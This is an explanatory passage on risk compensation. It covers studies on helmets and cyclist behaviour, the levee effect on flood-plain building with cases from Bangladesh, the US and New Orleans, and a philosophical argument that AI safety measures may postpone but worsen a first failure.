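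The count of 18 to two makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Most of the studies compared people who chose to wear helmets with people who didn't, and careful people are more likely to wear a helmet. Wearers could therefore be more careful than non-wearers even if helmets made each of them slightly bolder. Only three studies observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet.

In one of those three studies, cyclists who were used to helmets rode more slowly without one, while cyclists who weren't used to them showed no difference. Esmaeilikia and colleagues did not count the slower riding as support, because it doesn't prove that somebody who puts on a helmet for the first time will speed up. They are right about new wearers, but the result does suggest that regular wearers ride faster than they would without a helmet.

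On present evidence, risk compensation is a poor reason to oppose helmets. The two studies that suggest it happens came from the same laboratory and are weak evidence about cyclists. One found that motorists left less room when overtaking a researcher who wore a helmet, which is evidence about drivers. In the other, people wearing a helmet took more risks when inflating a balloon on a computer screen. In New South Wales, a law raised helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over from 25 to 77 per cent within a year, and cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often afterwards.

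### Levees and building on flood plains

Flood protection is a much stronger example of risk compensation. A *levee* is a raised bank that keeps a river off the land beside it. It stops small floods, so people build houses and factories on land that used to flood every few years. When a flood eventually comes over the levee or breaks it, far more buildings are in its path. The American geographer Gilbert White described this problem in the 1940s, and researchers now call it the *levee effect*.

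Levees make disasters rarer but more harmful when they lead people to build on the land they protect. Seat belts have the opposite effect if they make drivers reckless, since crashes become more common but less harmful. Suppose a river floods 1,000 houses once every ten years, an average of 100 houses a year. A levee is then built that holds back all but the worst flood in a century. If the town doesn't grow, the average falls to ten houses a year. If it grows to 5,000 houses, the average is 50 a year, half the original, but all 5,000 flood at once. The average rises above the original only if the town grows beyond 10,000 houses.

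A levee can reduce the average loss while making a catastrophe more likely. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the town behind the levee could recover from losing everything at once. The people who moved there also benefited from living on flat land near water, which a count of flooded houses leaves out.

Ruknul Ferdous and colleagues measured the effect of flood protection along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in 2020. The government had built a levee on only one bank in the 1960s and maintained only parts of it, so the researchers could compare two towns and two rural areas with different amounts of protection. Population density had grown most where protection was best. In the 2017 flood, the death rate was lower in the less protected areas. People there may have been better prepared because they were used to floods.

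Four places are too few to settle the matter, and governments tend to protect places they expect to grow. A nationwide US study by Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that urban growth on flood plains sped up by 62 per cent after levees were built there, compared with 29 per cent in the surrounding counties. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, but the difference suggests that levees attract building.

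Planners sometimes want flood protection to encourage new development. After a hurricane in 1965, Congress approved new levees around New Orleans. Raymond Burby, an American planning researcher, reported in 2006 that 79 per cent of the expected benefit was to come from new development that the levees would make possible. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina broke through the defences and flooded about 80 per cent of the city.

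### Safety measures that let AI systems grow

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a similar argument about artificial intelligence in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall further. They argue that safety measures can postpone an AI system's first serious failure until the system is more powerful and can do more damage. The argument holds only if a failure is certain, a later failure is expected to be worse, and safety measures delay the first failure. It doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

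Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply:

- *Optimism* denies that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage.
- *Mitigation* accepts that a failure will happen but tries to limit the harm, like a net under the climber. They answer that the same fallible people have to carry it out, and that some harm is irreversible.
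- *Holism* looks beyond the first failure. People might learn from it, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. They answer that learning may be too slow and the benefits are too uncertain to rely on.

The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose the possible damage doubles every year and a safety measure delays failure by two years, making the damage four times as great. The measure is still worthwhile if it gives more than a 75 per cent chance that the failure never happens. Looking only at the first failure can also mislead. In the paper's own example, a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger but still saves 2,000 people.

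A commenter on LessWrong's page about the paper *AI Safety* objected that the main safety proposal is to pause development rather than make continued development safer. The objection limits the paper's argument to measures that let development continue. Cappelen and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they list a ban on some AI research among the policies their argument might support.

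### When people are likely to offset a measure

James Hedlund, an American road safety specialist, suggested in 2000 that people compensate for a safety measure only if they know about it, it affects them in some way, they have a reason to take more risk, and they are free to do so. Few drivers know about the steel beams inside their car doors, so Evans expected almost no response to them. Drivers know about seat belts, but a belt doesn't change how the car handles. With anti-lock brakes, the car handles differently, and a driver in a hurry can use the better grip to go faster on a wet road.

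People can also respond to danger they notice. Traffic deaths fell in Sweden and Iceland when those countries switched from driving on the left to the right, although experts had expected more crashes. Drivers presumably took more care because everybody knew the roads had become confusing.

Levees meet all four of Hedlund's conditions, and the number of people exposed can keep growing for decades, whereas a driver can only go so much faster. That growth doesn't require carelessness, since each new family may be making a reasonable choice about its own house. Somebody who buys behind a levee built for a once-in-a-century flood has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing a larger one during a 30-year mortgage. Yet American lenders generally don't have to require flood insurance behind a levee that meets this standard. Requiring it, or limiting new building there, would preserve more of the protection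 that the levee provides.
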